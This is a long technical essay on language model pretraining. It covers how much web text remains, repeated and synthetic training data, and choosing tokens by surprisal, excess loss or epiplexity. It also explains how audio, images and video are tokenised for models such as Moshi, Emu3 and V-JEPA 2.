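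By the corrected formula, a model with 32 billion weights would need about 4.3 trillion training tokens to match Chinchilla's loss. Training it would take about 40 per cent more computing than training Chinchilla did, but processing each token for users would then take less than half as much. At roughly two operations per weight for each token, the smaller model uses less computing for training and use combined once it has processed about 3 trillion tokens for users.

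More text can make up for a smaller model only up to a point. For a model with 8 billion weights, the size term alone is 0.173, while Chinchilla's size and data terms add up to 0.157. By this formula, no amount of text would bring the smaller model's loss down to Chinchilla's. Developers also often improve small models by training them on the outputs of larger ones.

### How much text is left

Training small models on so much text uses up the supply sooner. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates the size of that supply. The 2024 revision starts from the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index. At an average of 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, those pages hold about 440 trillion tokens. The median estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion.

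| Public text | Median estimate, trillions of tokens | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Web pages in search indexes | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |

Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could use 10 to 40 per cent of this text after removing duplicates, and that training on the same text several times would have the same effect as training once on three to five times as much. The two adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens.

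The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this would likely happen between 2026 and 2032, with a median date of 2028, or slightly earlier if developers kept training small models on large amounts of text. The first version of their estimate gave an earlier date. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the estimate, attributes the change to evidence that carefully filtered web pages work well and that models can learn from repeated text.

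The open models of 2026 were trained on less text than the trend projected. At 2.4 times a year, a training set of 10 trillion tokens would have grown to about 58 trillion by 2026, compared with 20.7 trillion for JoyAI-LLM Flash. The projection could still be right, because it concerned the largest training sets, and the companies with the most computing power rarely publish theirs. But usable text may be scarcer than the estimate assumed. FineWeb kept 15 trillion tokens, about 12 per cent of the estimated size of Common Crawl, and the web pool for Olmo 3 was about 6 per cent. Both corpora exclude languages other than English, so the usable share of the whole archive is higher.

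### Training on the same text again

According to figures that Kim and colleagues cite, web text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the computing used for pretraining has been growing fourfold a year. The simplest way to use the extra computing is to train on the same text more than once. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that four passes over a quarter of the text worked about as well as one pass over all of it, but that further passes helped less and less.

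Kim and colleagues found that extra passes over the same text can make a model worse, which Muennighoff and colleagues' formula doesn't allow for. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text and measured the loss on text held back from training. After enough passes the loss began to rise, because the models were memorising the training text at the expense of patterns that carry over to new text. Using larger models didn't prevent this, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

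Much stronger weight decay did help. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update, which makes memorising individual passages harder. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss kept falling as the models grew. Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. They extended the measured curves to estimate the lowest loss that each approach could reach:

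| Method, with 200 million tokens of text | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Usual training, with the best size and number of passes | 3.75 |
| Stronger weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of models with 300 million weights each | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of models, unlimited size | 3.17 |

Usual training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last row, which assumes an unlimited number of models. An actual ensemble of five models matched usual training on 3.75 times as much text. A single model, which takes less compute to run than an ensemble, kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage. It had 300 million weights and was trained on the original text plus text generated by eight models of its own size.

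These experiments used between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens, thousands of times fewer than a real pretraining run. Kim and colleagues expect the savings to persist at larger scales because the loss fell at nearly the same rate for all three approaches as they added text, but this extrapolates far beyond the amounts they tested. They also trained an existing model further on mathematical text. An ensemble using 4 billion tokens scored 40.6 per cent on average, compared with 39.2 for a single model given 73 billion. Part of that saving came from smaller batches, which alone raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5. The model given 73 billion tokens was not trained with these smaller batches.

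The useful number of passes over the same text depends on the setting. Ettinger and colleagues avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times. Kim and colleagues' best single models were trained for 8 or 16 passes. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), accuracy in mathematics peaked after about 50 passes over 100 million tokens and then fell sharply. That model had already completed pretraining, and its mathematics data was mixed with general text, which may explain why accuracy kept improving through so many passes.

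*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that adjusting the batch size and making a few changes to the training method, such as joining documents differently on each pass, substantially lowered the loss that models could reach by training repeatedly on the same text. But reaching the lowest loss could take more updates than is practical. Each update has to wait for the one before it, so adding processors does not remove the delay.

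### Synthetic and rewritten text

Developers also use language models to produce new training text, often by rewriting existing pages as clearer explanations or as questions and answers. Ettinger and colleagues put no such text in the main pretraining mix for Olmo 3, but about 57 per cent of the midtraining mix was synthetic, according to their list of sources.

Ettinger and colleagues found that only some forms of rewriting help. They compared parts of Nemotron-CC, a web corpus from Nvidia that includes synthetic text, with natural web pages. Varied question-and-answer pairs raised the average score by 1.9 points on questions outside science and technology and by 1.5 points on short written answers. On science questions, the pairs did no better than the best 5 per cent of web pages. The other four kinds of synthetic text, including summaries and extracted lists of facts, all did worse than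 natural text, and the researchers left them out.

Gains were larger in mathematics. After extra training on 10 billion tokens that included rewritten mathematical web pages, a model's score rose by 18.5 points on competition problems and by 27.4 on school problems. Ettinger and colleagues compared these scores with the model's scores before the extra training, so the gains include the effect of training on more mathematics, whether rewritten or not.

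A rewriting model such as Qwen3, which produced this text, has learned from a very large corpus. It can add steps and explanations that the original page lacked, so the new model learns partly from Qwen3's knowledge. This is useful to a developer with a weaker model, but it does not show that the strongest models can replace human text with their own.

In a test without a stronger teacher, Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million weights, had it generate text without a prompt, and trained a new model of the same size on a mix of this text and the original training text. The new model did better than its teacher. Since both had learned from the same 200 million tokens, the gain came from using that text more fully. Including the original text mattered because other studies had found that models can get worse when they train on generated text.

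### Whether pretraining has stalled

In late 2024, news reports claimed that adding computing power to pretraining no longer improved models enough. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm these reports when it disappointed many people. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Earlier GPT releases had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, but GPT-5, released that summer, did not follow this pattern.

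The scaling law itself implies smaller gains from each increase in computing, so a disappointing product does not mean that the law has failed. By the corrected formula, using a hundred times Chinchilla's computing, with ten times the weights and ten times the text, would lower the loss from 1.974 to 1.886. Another hundredfold increase would lower it to 1.848, a gain less than half as large, and would need 140 trillion tokens, about as many as the estimated contents of Common Crawl before any cleaning. GPT-4.5 could have reached its expected loss and still been poor value compared with better data or [more reinforcement learning](#).

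Published models show that developers still invest in pretraining. JoyAI-LLM Flash, though only mid-sized, was pretrained on about twice as many tokens as the largest training sets of 2024 contained. The computing power available for pretraining has also grown. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Epoch AI also finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their computing power faster than the world as a whole.

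These totals include reinforcement learning, experiments and serving users, so we can't tell from them how much of the increase went to pretraining. They are evidence that developers are still scaling up, but a developer could be buying many more chips while its largest pretraining runs grow slowly. Epoch AI expects a different constraint, chip production, within a few years. If OpenAI and Anthropic use a much larger share of the world's AI chips, their computing power can grow only about as fast as total chip production.

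## Why hard-to-predict data teaches more, and when it is only noise

The scaling law counts all training tokens equally. But a model that has already seen "the United States of America" thousands of times learns almost nothing from seeing it again, while it may learn a lot from a proof step it failed to predict. As fresh text runs short, developers have more reason to ask which tokens are worth training on.

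### How surprise sets the size of an update

The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. For a loss in natural units, the slopes with respect to these scores are simple:

slope for the true token's score = p − 1

slope for any other token's score = the probability the model gave that token

Here p is the probability the model gave to the true token. An update moves against the slope, so it raises the true token's score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers each alternative's score in proportion to that alternative's probability.

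| Probability of the true token | Surprisal | Upward push on its score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.014 bits | 0.01 |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| 1/64 | 6 bits | 0.984 |
| 1/1,024 | 10 bits | 0.999 |

A token to which the model gave a 99 per cent probability produces a push about a hundred times weaker than one to which it gave a probability near zero. Once surprise exceeds a few bits, more of it hardly strengthens the push. The resulting change in the weights also depends on the rest of the network, so the table covers only the first step in calculating that change.

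A model can receive strong pushes and still learn nothing, because pushes from different examples can cancel out. Suppose many sentences in the corpus begin "Bob's favourite colour is", each about a different Bob, with nothing earlier in the text to reveal the answer. Half the Bobs like blue, a quarter like green, and an eighth each like red and yellow. The average push on each colour's score equals its true frequency minus the probability the model gives it. A model that starts with a probability of 1/4 for each colour therefore learns that blue is the most common, and its average surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1.75. After that, the average push is zero. Each new Bob still causes a sizeable update, but the updates towards blue undo those towards the other colours. The remaining 1.75 bits are part of the irreducible loss.

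### The detective novel

In 2019, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a well-known example of the opposite case, quoted in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). Near the end of a murder mystery, the text reveals the murderer's name. Sutskever argued that a model able to predict the name must have inferred it from the evidence.

With six equally likely suspects, a model that ignores the plot has a surprisal of 2.6 bits at the culprit's name. One that follows the clues and is 90 per cent sure of the right suspect has a surprisal of 0.15 bits. Early in training, a model might give the culprit's name and Bob's favourite colour the same probability, say 1/4, and training then pushes both true tokens up equally hard. Across thousands of mysteries, though, some ways of using the earlier text lower the loss on the name but not on the colour, and the updates that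 strengthen them add up.

Predicting a text can demand an ability that writing it did not. Finzi and colleagues point out that a mystery novelist may never have solved the mystery. The novelist can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, while a predictor has to reason back from the clues to the murderer.

Sutskever's "must" is too strong, because a model could also guess the culprit from the habits of the genre or remember the solution from a plot summary elsewhere in its corpus. Some mysteries also have no solution a reader could find. *Modeling Fair Play in Detective Stories* (2025) describes an inherent tension between a story's coherence and its surprise. If the author withholds the decisive clue, the culprit's name is closer to noise, like Bob's favourite colour, however carefully the model reads.

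### Which tokens a model learns, and when

Models learn the easy regularities first. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five small models and recorded the surprisal of a million tokens from unseen text at 222 points during each run. After 100 updates, 99.8 per cent of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 updates, most of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". The models' predictions at this stage were closest to those based on the frequency of single tokens, and later came to resemble those based on the previous token, then the previous two, and so on. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found the same progression in every model it tested.

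Tokens that still had high surprisal at the end of training tended to be learned late. Their surprisal was also more likely to rise for long stretches during training, which Chang and colleagues call forgetting. Average loss can therefore fall smoothly while the loss on single tokens swings widely.

In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) sorted tokens by how their loss changed during training. They continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens, they measured its loss on about 320,000 tokens held out of training.

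| Loss during the extra training | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% |
| Fell from high to low | 26% |
| Rose from low to high | 12% |
| High throughout | 11% |

The model's predictions improved markedly on only about a quarter of the tokens. The share would probably be larger in a model trained from scratch, since TinyLlama had finished pretraining and already predicted half the tokens well. For some tokens the loss stayed high, which Lin and colleagues attribute to inherently unpredictable text, and they found that many of these tokens were noisy.

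### Selecting tokens with a reference model

A high loss cannot tell a developer whether a token is difficult or merely random. Lin and colleagues used a second model to separate the two. They trained this reference model on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematics, then subtracted its loss on each token from the loss of the model in training:

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

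Some illustrative figures show how the subtraction works:

| Token | Model in training | Reference model | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "of" after "the sum" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| The result of a calculation | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| A commenter's random username | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.2 |

The username has the highest loss, but the reference model cannot predict it either. The result of the calculation has the largest excess loss because a model with better mathematical training can predict it. In each batch, the small model was trained to predict only the 60 per cent of tokens with the largest excess loss, and a larger model based on Mistral-7B only the top 70 per cent. The other tokens stayed in the text as context.

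On the same web pages, this selection raised the small model's average score on nine mathematics tests to 38.1 per cent, from 21.6 per cent with ordinary training. The larger model's score rose from 55.8 to 66.2 per cent. That was close to the 68.4 per cent of DeepSeekMath-7B, which had trained on 500 billion tokens of mathematical data, compared with 10.5 billion selected tokens here. In a broader experiment with 80 billion tokens of general text, code and mathematics, selection raised the average score on 15 tests by 6.8 points.

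Part of the improvement may have come from the reference data, which included problems written by GPT models and other curated material, while the models in the ordinary runs trained on the web pages alone. When Lin and colleagues tried the method without high-quality reference data, the average gain was at most 3.3 points. After further training on worked solutions that used software tools, the advantage also shrank to 6.2 points for the small model and 2.7 for the large one, though on a partly different set of tests. The results are good evidence that a developer who knows the target can choose tokens that help a model reach it, but weaker evidence that the method can separate learnable tokens from noise in general.

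Later researchers have scored tokens in other ways. To find tokens that depend on distant text, some compare a token's loss given a long passage with its loss given only the last part. These methods still score a token by how well a model predicts it.

### Tokens as targets and as context

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* that each token has two roles. It is first a target that the model predicts, and then part of the context from which the model predicts later tokens. A token's own loss measures only its role as a target.

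To separate a token's role as a prediction target from its role as context, researchers replaced about 10 per cent of the tokens in a training corpus. Some models had to predict the wrong tokens from correct context, while others read the wrong tokens as context but had to predict the correct ones. The researchers also compared random replacements with replacements suggested by a language model that saw only the preceding words. In the sentence "The doctor prescribed insulin because her blood sugar was high", a random replacement for "insulin" might be "trombone", while the language model might suggest "antibiotics".

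The random errors did more damage to the model's predictions on clean text when they were used as targets, while the plausible errors did more when they were used as context. The same reversal appeared in three families of models, at sizes from 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. A further experiment used replacements that fitted the earlier words better. These did slightly less damage as context if they also fitted the words that followed, and more if they did not. A plausible error such as "antibiotics" suggests the wrong ending, whereas a model may learn more easily to ignore a random one such as "trombone".

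Yuan and colleagues then tested the remedy that loss-based selection offers. They gave the training software the exact positions of the plausible errors and removed the loss there. This recovered none of the damage, and one model became slightly worse. In another run, they kept the loss but marked each wrong token as unreliable, so that the model could use the mark when predicting later tokens. This recovered about 40 per cent of the damage.

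Lin and colleagues' method has the same weakness because it also leaves unselected tokens in the context. But Yuan and colleagues inserted their errors artificially and did not rerun the method on ordinary web pages, so their result does not refute the earlier gains. It mainly shows that a misleading token can still do harm when its loss is ignored.

Fluent synthetic text can also have a low loss and still be poor evidence about what comes next. In another test, Yuan and colleagues let a model continue a human passage for 32 tokens and then returned to the original text. When the model always chose its most probable token, the generated stretch was very easy to predict, but it raised the loss on the first human token after it by 9.6, compared with 6.4 for a stretch of random tokens. The experiment does not measure the harm from training on a wholly synthetic document, which contains no switch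 back to human text.

### When a model memorises the noise

Unpredictable tokens do more harm when developers train on a small corpus many times. For example, if the corpus mentions the favorite colors of several people named Bob, the updates from those mentions roughly cancel out on the first pass. By the twentieth pass, a large model can lower its loss by memorizing which Bob likes green, which does not help it predict anyone else's favorite color.

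In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, Wang and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same mathematical text and tested it on other text. They compared tokens by entropy, which is the surprisal a model expects on average before it sees the token, so low entropy means a confident prediction. For the half of the tokens that the original model predicted most confidently, the loss soon fell close to zero and stayed there. For the least predictable quarter, it fell at first and then rose sharply, so the decline in general ability was concentrated in the harder tokens.

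The proposed remedy, EntroDrop, replaces some of the predictable tokens in the input with an average of the whole vocabulary's representations. The hard tokens then appear in a slightly different context on each pass through the data, so memorising exact sequences helps less. Replacing many tokens early would slow learning, so EntroDrop replaces few at first and more as memorisation sets in. In tests on models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, it did better than weight decay and other common safeguards on mathematics and code, and models could train for longer before their scores fell.

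Wang and colleagues argue that high-entropy tokens carry more informative gradients. That is true of the result of a calculation but not of a random username, and their entropy measure does not distinguish the two. EntroDrop partly avoids this problem because it leaves all high-entropy tokens unchanged.

Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, instead set a minimum loss for each token. They argue that a model generalises less well if training pushes its loss below the true entropy of the text. For Bob's favourite colour, a loss below 1.75 bits would mean the model had begun to memorise individual Bobs. They report that small models generalised better when training aimed for an estimated entropy on each token instead of the lowest possible loss. But the estimates come from other models, so an error could stop training on a token the model could still learn from.

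### Measuring learnable structure

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of how much a whole dataset can teach. They call it epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". It starts from a two-part code, a way of sending data to someone else by first sending a model and then sending the data compressed with that model:

total length = length of the model + length of the data, given the model

A more elaborate model takes more bits to describe but may compress the data better. Suppose the data take up a million bits and there are three candidate models, again with illustrative figures:

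| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as random | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Captures the main patterns | 50,000 | 700,000 | 750,000 |
| Also memorises many details | 400,000 | 450,000 | 850,000 |

The second model gives the shortest total. The 50,000 bits that describe it are the epiplexity of the data, and the other 700,000 are the time-bounded entropy, which is the part that still looks random. The third model compresses the data further, but describing the model adds more bits than the extra compression saves. Fair coin flips have almost no epiplexity, since no model does better than one that treats them as random. A long string of alternating zeros and ones also has almost none, because a very short program describes it completely.

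"Time-bounded" refers to a limit on how much computing the model may use. Whether data looks random can depend heavily on this limit. For example, a pseudorandom number generator turns a short starting value into millions of digits. An observer with unlimited computing could find the starting value by trying every possibility and then predict the remaining digits, but the digits of a good generator look random to an observer with realistic computing. Finzi and colleagues prove that such digits have nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

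No one can search all possible programs, so they estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simplest estimate uses the scheme in which a sender and a receiver train identical copies of a model and transmit each batch in compressed form. The total length of those transmissions is the sum of the surprisals during training. It pays for the training data and also, in effect, for the trained model, which the receiver now has. Subtracting what the same data would cost under the finished model leaves an estimate for the model alone:

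model length ≈ sum over all training tokens of (surprisal when the model first saw the token − surprisal under the finished model)

On a chart of training loss, this is the area between the curve and the final loss. Suppose a model trains on four batches of a million tokens each, with average losses of 8, 5, 4 and 3.5 bits per token, and the final loss is 3.5. The area is then 4.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 6.5 million bits. If the data are random, the loss never falls and the area is zero. If the data are simple, the loss falls at once and then levels off, so the area is also small. The area is large only when the loss keeps falling for a long time. To complete the estimate, Finzi and colleagues try different model sizes and amounts of training within the computing limit, and choose the combination with the shortest two-part code.

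This estimate is not rigorous. Both lengths in the subtraction are upper limits on the true values, so their difference could be higher or lower than the true difference. The argument also does not show that a program of the estimated length could run within the time allowed. A more careful method trains a student model on tokens that a teacher model generates, and counts the bits needed to convey the differences between the teacher's predictions and the student's. This takes 2 to 10 times as long. In the researchers' tests, the simple estimate was usually several times larger than the more careful one, but the two methods ranked datasets in a similar order.

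### Three cellular automata

Cellular automata make the difference between randomness and structure easier to see because simple rules generate all the data. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on 100 million tokens per rule to predict what a random row of 64 cells becomes after 48 steps.

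| Rule | New value of a cell | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Fell quickly to its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | 1 if exactly one of these is true: the left neighbour is 1; the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Did not improve | High | Almost none |
| 54 | Flips if either neighbour is 1; otherwise stays the same | Fell slowly and kept falling | Medium | High |

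Rule 15 moves the pattern one cell to the right at each step and flips every value. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, so the model needs to learn only that the pattern has moved 48 places. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the models learned nothing from it. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a model can predict part of the outcome by learning how these patterns behave.

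All three programs are about equally short, and none involves chance after the starting row, so an observer with enough computing power could apply any of the rules 48 times without mistakes. The loss under rule 30 is therefore irreducible only for learners like the models in this experiment, whereas Bob's favourite colour would remain uncertain with any amount of computing power.

More computing usually lets a model extract more structure, but Finzi and colleagues found an exception with rule 54. They compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that worked through the intermediate rows. As computing increased, epiplexity first rose because the direct model learned more about the travelling patterns. Above a certain point, the step-by-step model gave the shorter code and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because that model had learned the rule itself, which takes far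 fewer bits to describe. High epiplexity can therefore mean that a learner lacks the computing for a simpler explanation. The researchers expect such cases to be rare with natural data, where the simpler explanation might be a simulation of the underlying physics.

Another experiment resembles the detective novel, whose author knows the murderer while the reader has to work it out. Models had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 on a 32-cell row. The program that produced the data used the whole row, but some of the starting cells were missing from the models' input. The models had to infer those cells from the part of the result they had already seen. They managed this when few cells were missing, and measured epiplexity rose. But the computing they needed grew exponentially with the number of missing cells, as it would if they were checking every possible combination. A model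 may therefore learn nothing from a solvable puzzle if solving it takes more computing than the training budget allows.

### Chess games in two orders

By the chain rule, a perfect predictor's total surprisal on a text is the same whatever order the parts come in. For a limited learner, order can matter a lot. If a document gives two large prime numbers and then their product, the learner can predict the product by multiplying, but if the product comes first, predicting the primes requires factoring it, which is far harder.

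Finzi and colleagues tested a milder version with games from the chess site Lichess. They trained some models on the moves of each game followed by the final position of the pieces, and others on the final position followed by the moves. The first order is easier because the moves determine the final position. In the second, the model has to predict moves that lead to a given position. With enough compute, the second order gave a higher final loss and higher epiplexity. With little compute, the two orders gave the same results, probably because the models had learned only surface patterns that both orders share.

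The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on two new tasks. The models were equally accurate at chess puzzles, which require finding the best move, but those trained on the harder order were clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Finzi and colleagues suggest that inferring the missing moves had forced these models to represent the board more fully. Familiarity may also have helped, because both new tasks begin with a position and only the harder order had trained models to start from one. Either way, a developer who chose the dataset with the lower final loss would have picked the one that prepared models less well for the second task.

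By the same measure, text has more epiplexity than images or video, which may help explain why training on text carries over to many other tasks.

### Choosing data by speed of learning or by difficulty

If a falling loss is a sign of learning, a developer can train more on the data sources whose loss is falling fastest. Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), a method Yiding Jiang and colleagues published in 2025, does this by fitting a curve to the loss on each source and adjusting the mixture during training. It needs no reference model and no list of target tasks. Finzi and colleagues describe a test of ADO on models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 125 billion tokens from the Pile, an open corpus. The models trained with ADO did better on a set of seven tasks than those trained with ordinary sampling, and they predicted text from two other web corpora more accurately.

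Finzi and colleagues estimate that ADO also selected data with higher epiplexity. This only weakly supports their measure, because they estimated it from the area under the loss curve, which a method that favours falling losses will tend to increase. The better results on separate tasks are more informative. Sources with fast-falling losses often start with high losses, so a run that uses more of them can have a higher training loss even though the model learns more.

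Developers can also select data before training by ranking examples from easy to hard and discarding some of them, which is known as data pruning. In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Ben Sorscher and colleagues found that keeping the hard examples works better when data is plentiful, since the easy ones mostly repeat what the model has learned. When data is scarce, it is better to keep the easy examples, because a model needs the basic patterns before it can use the exceptions. Their theory used a simplified learner, and their experiments used image classifiers. With a good ranking, the error fell faster as data increased than the usual scaling laws predict.

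Web text is harder to rank. A common approach scores each document by its perplexity under some model, but perplexity is computed from the average token loss, so it also fails to distinguish text a model can learn from and noise. A rule that kept the documents with the highest perplexity could keep both a difficult proof and a configuration file full of randomly generated passwords.

### Structure that does not help

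Epiplexity avoids that mistake, because random passwords add almost nothing to it. But it includes all kinds of structure, even structure that is irrelevant to what a developer wants the model to do. For example, a model could learn a great deal about the travelling patterns of rule 54 without getting better at law. Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any given task.

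*Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) tests a rough version of epiplexity as the training objective for an image model. The paper constructs two sets of image features that score identically on this objective, although a simple classifier can sort the images perfectly using one set and no better than chance using the other. It also reports on small models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The model whose features another network could predict best reached 3.3 per cent accuracy in naming the objects, while one with much less predictable features reached 7.0 per cent. Both accuracies are very low and come from short runs by researchers at a small company, and the objective only approximates Finzi and colleagues' definition of epiplexity. The constructed example is stronger evidence because it does not depend on how well a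 model was trained.

A developer choosing between two richly structured corpora therefore still needs to train small models on each and test them on the tasks that matter. Ettinger and colleagues did this when they chose the data mixture for Olmo 3.

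## Prediction on audio, images and video

Next-token prediction works on any data that software can split into tokens, including audio, images and video. Recordings could therefore supplement the limited supply of text. But a model usually learns much less from a token of audio or video than from a token of text, and researchers disagree about whether models should predict such data token by token.

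### How sound and pictures become tokens

A recording is a long series of air-pressure measurements, and a photograph is a grid of brightness values. A neural codec converts either into tokens and back. Its encoder turns the signal into a shorter series of vectors (lists of numbers). Vector quantisation then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed table called the codebook. The entry's position in the table is the token, and a decoder rebuilds the signal from the chosen entries.

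A single codebook would have to be impossibly large to capture speech in detail, so audio codecs apply several in turn, a method called residual quantisation. Suppose the encoder's output is the number 7.3 and the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10. The nearest entry is 5, which leaves an error of 2.3. If the second codebook contains −2, 0 and 2, the codec picks 2 as the closest match to that error, which leaves 0.3.

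*Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) introduces Mimi, a codec for a spoken dialogue model from the French laboratory Kyutai. Mimi converts audio with 24,000 measurements a second into 12.5 sets of eight tokens a second, with each token drawn from a codebook of 2,048 entries. Seven of the eight tokens come from residual quantisation and carry acoustic detail, such as the sound of the voice. The other comes from a separate codebook and mostly carries the content of the speech, because it is trained to match the output of WavLM, an existing speech model.

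*Emu3* (2024) describes a codec that turns each 8 × 8 block of pixels in an image into one token. The codec also merges every four frames of video, so a four-frame clip takes no more tokens than a single image.

| Material | Tokens | Possible values per token |
|---|---|---|
| One second of English speech, written as text | 3 to 4 | 32,000 |
| One second of speech in Mimi | 100 | 2,048 |
| One image of 512 × 512 pixels in Emu3 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
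| One video frame of that size in Emu3 | 1,024 | 32,768 |

Some models process images without a codebook. They cut an image into square patches and use a simple layer to turn each patch's pixel values into a vector. This keeps detail that quantisation would discard, but it leaves no finite list of possible patches to assign probabilities to. Such a model can therefore take images as input but needs another method to produce them.

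### Predicting everything as tokens

Emu3, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is a single transformer with 8 billion weights, trained from scratch on text, images and video. It treats picture tokens much like words, and its vocabulary of 184,622 tokens covers all three media. Most training documents put a caption before the picture's tokens, which teaches the model to generate images from text, while others put the caption last, which teaches it to describe images. Because one image contains thousands of tokens, Emu3's training halves the weight of picture tokens in the loss to keep them from dominating. Length is a harder problem, since the 131,072 tokens Emu3 can handle at once amount to about five seconds of video at 512 × 512 pixels and 24 frames a second.

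Emu3 scored 0.66 on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their prompts. Among diffusion models, SDXL scored 0.55, DALL-E 3 scored 0.67 and Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.74. (A program that expands short prompts helped Emu3 and DALL-E 3.) Human judges also rated Emu3 above SDXL and level with DALL-E 3, though on only 100 prompts. But Emu3 did worse than the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a statistical measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real photographs, scoring 12.8 against 9.9 (lower is better). These results show that next-token prediction can produce competitive images, but they don't support the paper's subtitle, "Next-Token Prediction is All You Need".

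A large model would be too slow for live conversation if it generated Mimi's 100 tokens a second one after another, so Moshi splits the work between two transformers. The larger one, with 7 billion weights, runs once every 80 milliseconds and summarises the conversation so far. A much smaller one then predicts the 17 tokens for that moment: eight for Moshi's voice, eight for the user's, and one text token that transcribes what Moshi is saying. During a live conversation, the system replaces its predictions of the user's voice with the real audio.

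The model predicts the text token first at each step, so it generates words before the matching sounds. Défossez and colleagues call this the inner monologue, and in their tests it was among the design choices that most improved speech quality. The same network can also transcribe speech if the text is delayed to follow the audio, or read text aloud if the text comes further ahead.

Moshi's training relies heavily on text. Its large transformer started as a language model trained on 2.1 trillion tokens of text, then trained on 7 million hours of audio. Half the updates in the audio stage used only text, to stop the model forgetting what it knew. In the final loss given in the *Moshi* paper, each token for the content of speech counts about half as much as the text token, and each token for acoustic detail counts about one two-hundredth as much.

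Later researchers have built on this design. *Human-1 by Josh Talks* (2026) adapts Moshi to Hindi and keeps Mimi unchanged because Mimi reproduces Hindi speech well enough. It could not reuse Moshi's text tokenizer, so the model had to learn its text representations from scratch. *RetroThinker* (2026), a paper on reasoning in speech models, also uses Moshi.

### Diffusion for continuous data

Diffusion avoids the loss of detail that codebooks cause. For images, training adds random noise to a picture, or to a continuous representation of it, and the network learns to remove the noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

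Several models combine diffusion with next-token prediction. Emu (2023), a predecessor of Emu3, predicts either the next text token or the next image vector, and a separate diffusion model turns the predicted vectors into a picture. Transfusion (2024) trains one transformer to predict text tokens and remove noise from images. According to the comparison in *Emu3*, Transfusion scored 6.8 on resemblance to real photographs, much better than Emu3. It scored slightly lower than Emu3 on GenEval, at 0.63, but without expanded prompts. Diffusion still seemed to have an advantage in realism in 2024. It suits live speech less well, since Défossez and colleagues note that existing diffusion models for audio could not stream their output.

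### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A model that predicts every pixel in a video of a windy field has to predict the position of each blade of grass, which is mostly noise. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a video model trained at Meta that can ignore such details.

The software cuts a video clip into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels across two frames and removes some of them. An encoder turns the remaining blocks into vectors, and a second network, the predictor, uses these to predict vectors for the missing blocks. Another copy of the encoder, which receives the whole clip, produces the correct vectors. The loss is the difference between the predicted and correct vectors.

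If the encoder gave every block the same vector, the prediction would always be right and the model would learn nothing. To prevent this, the weights of the second copy of the encoder are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's weights, rather than being adjusted directly by training.

This is a form of masked prediction, not next-token prediction. It produces no probabilities, so researchers cannot convert its loss into bits and compare it with a language model's loss. They have to judge the encoder by what it can do after training.

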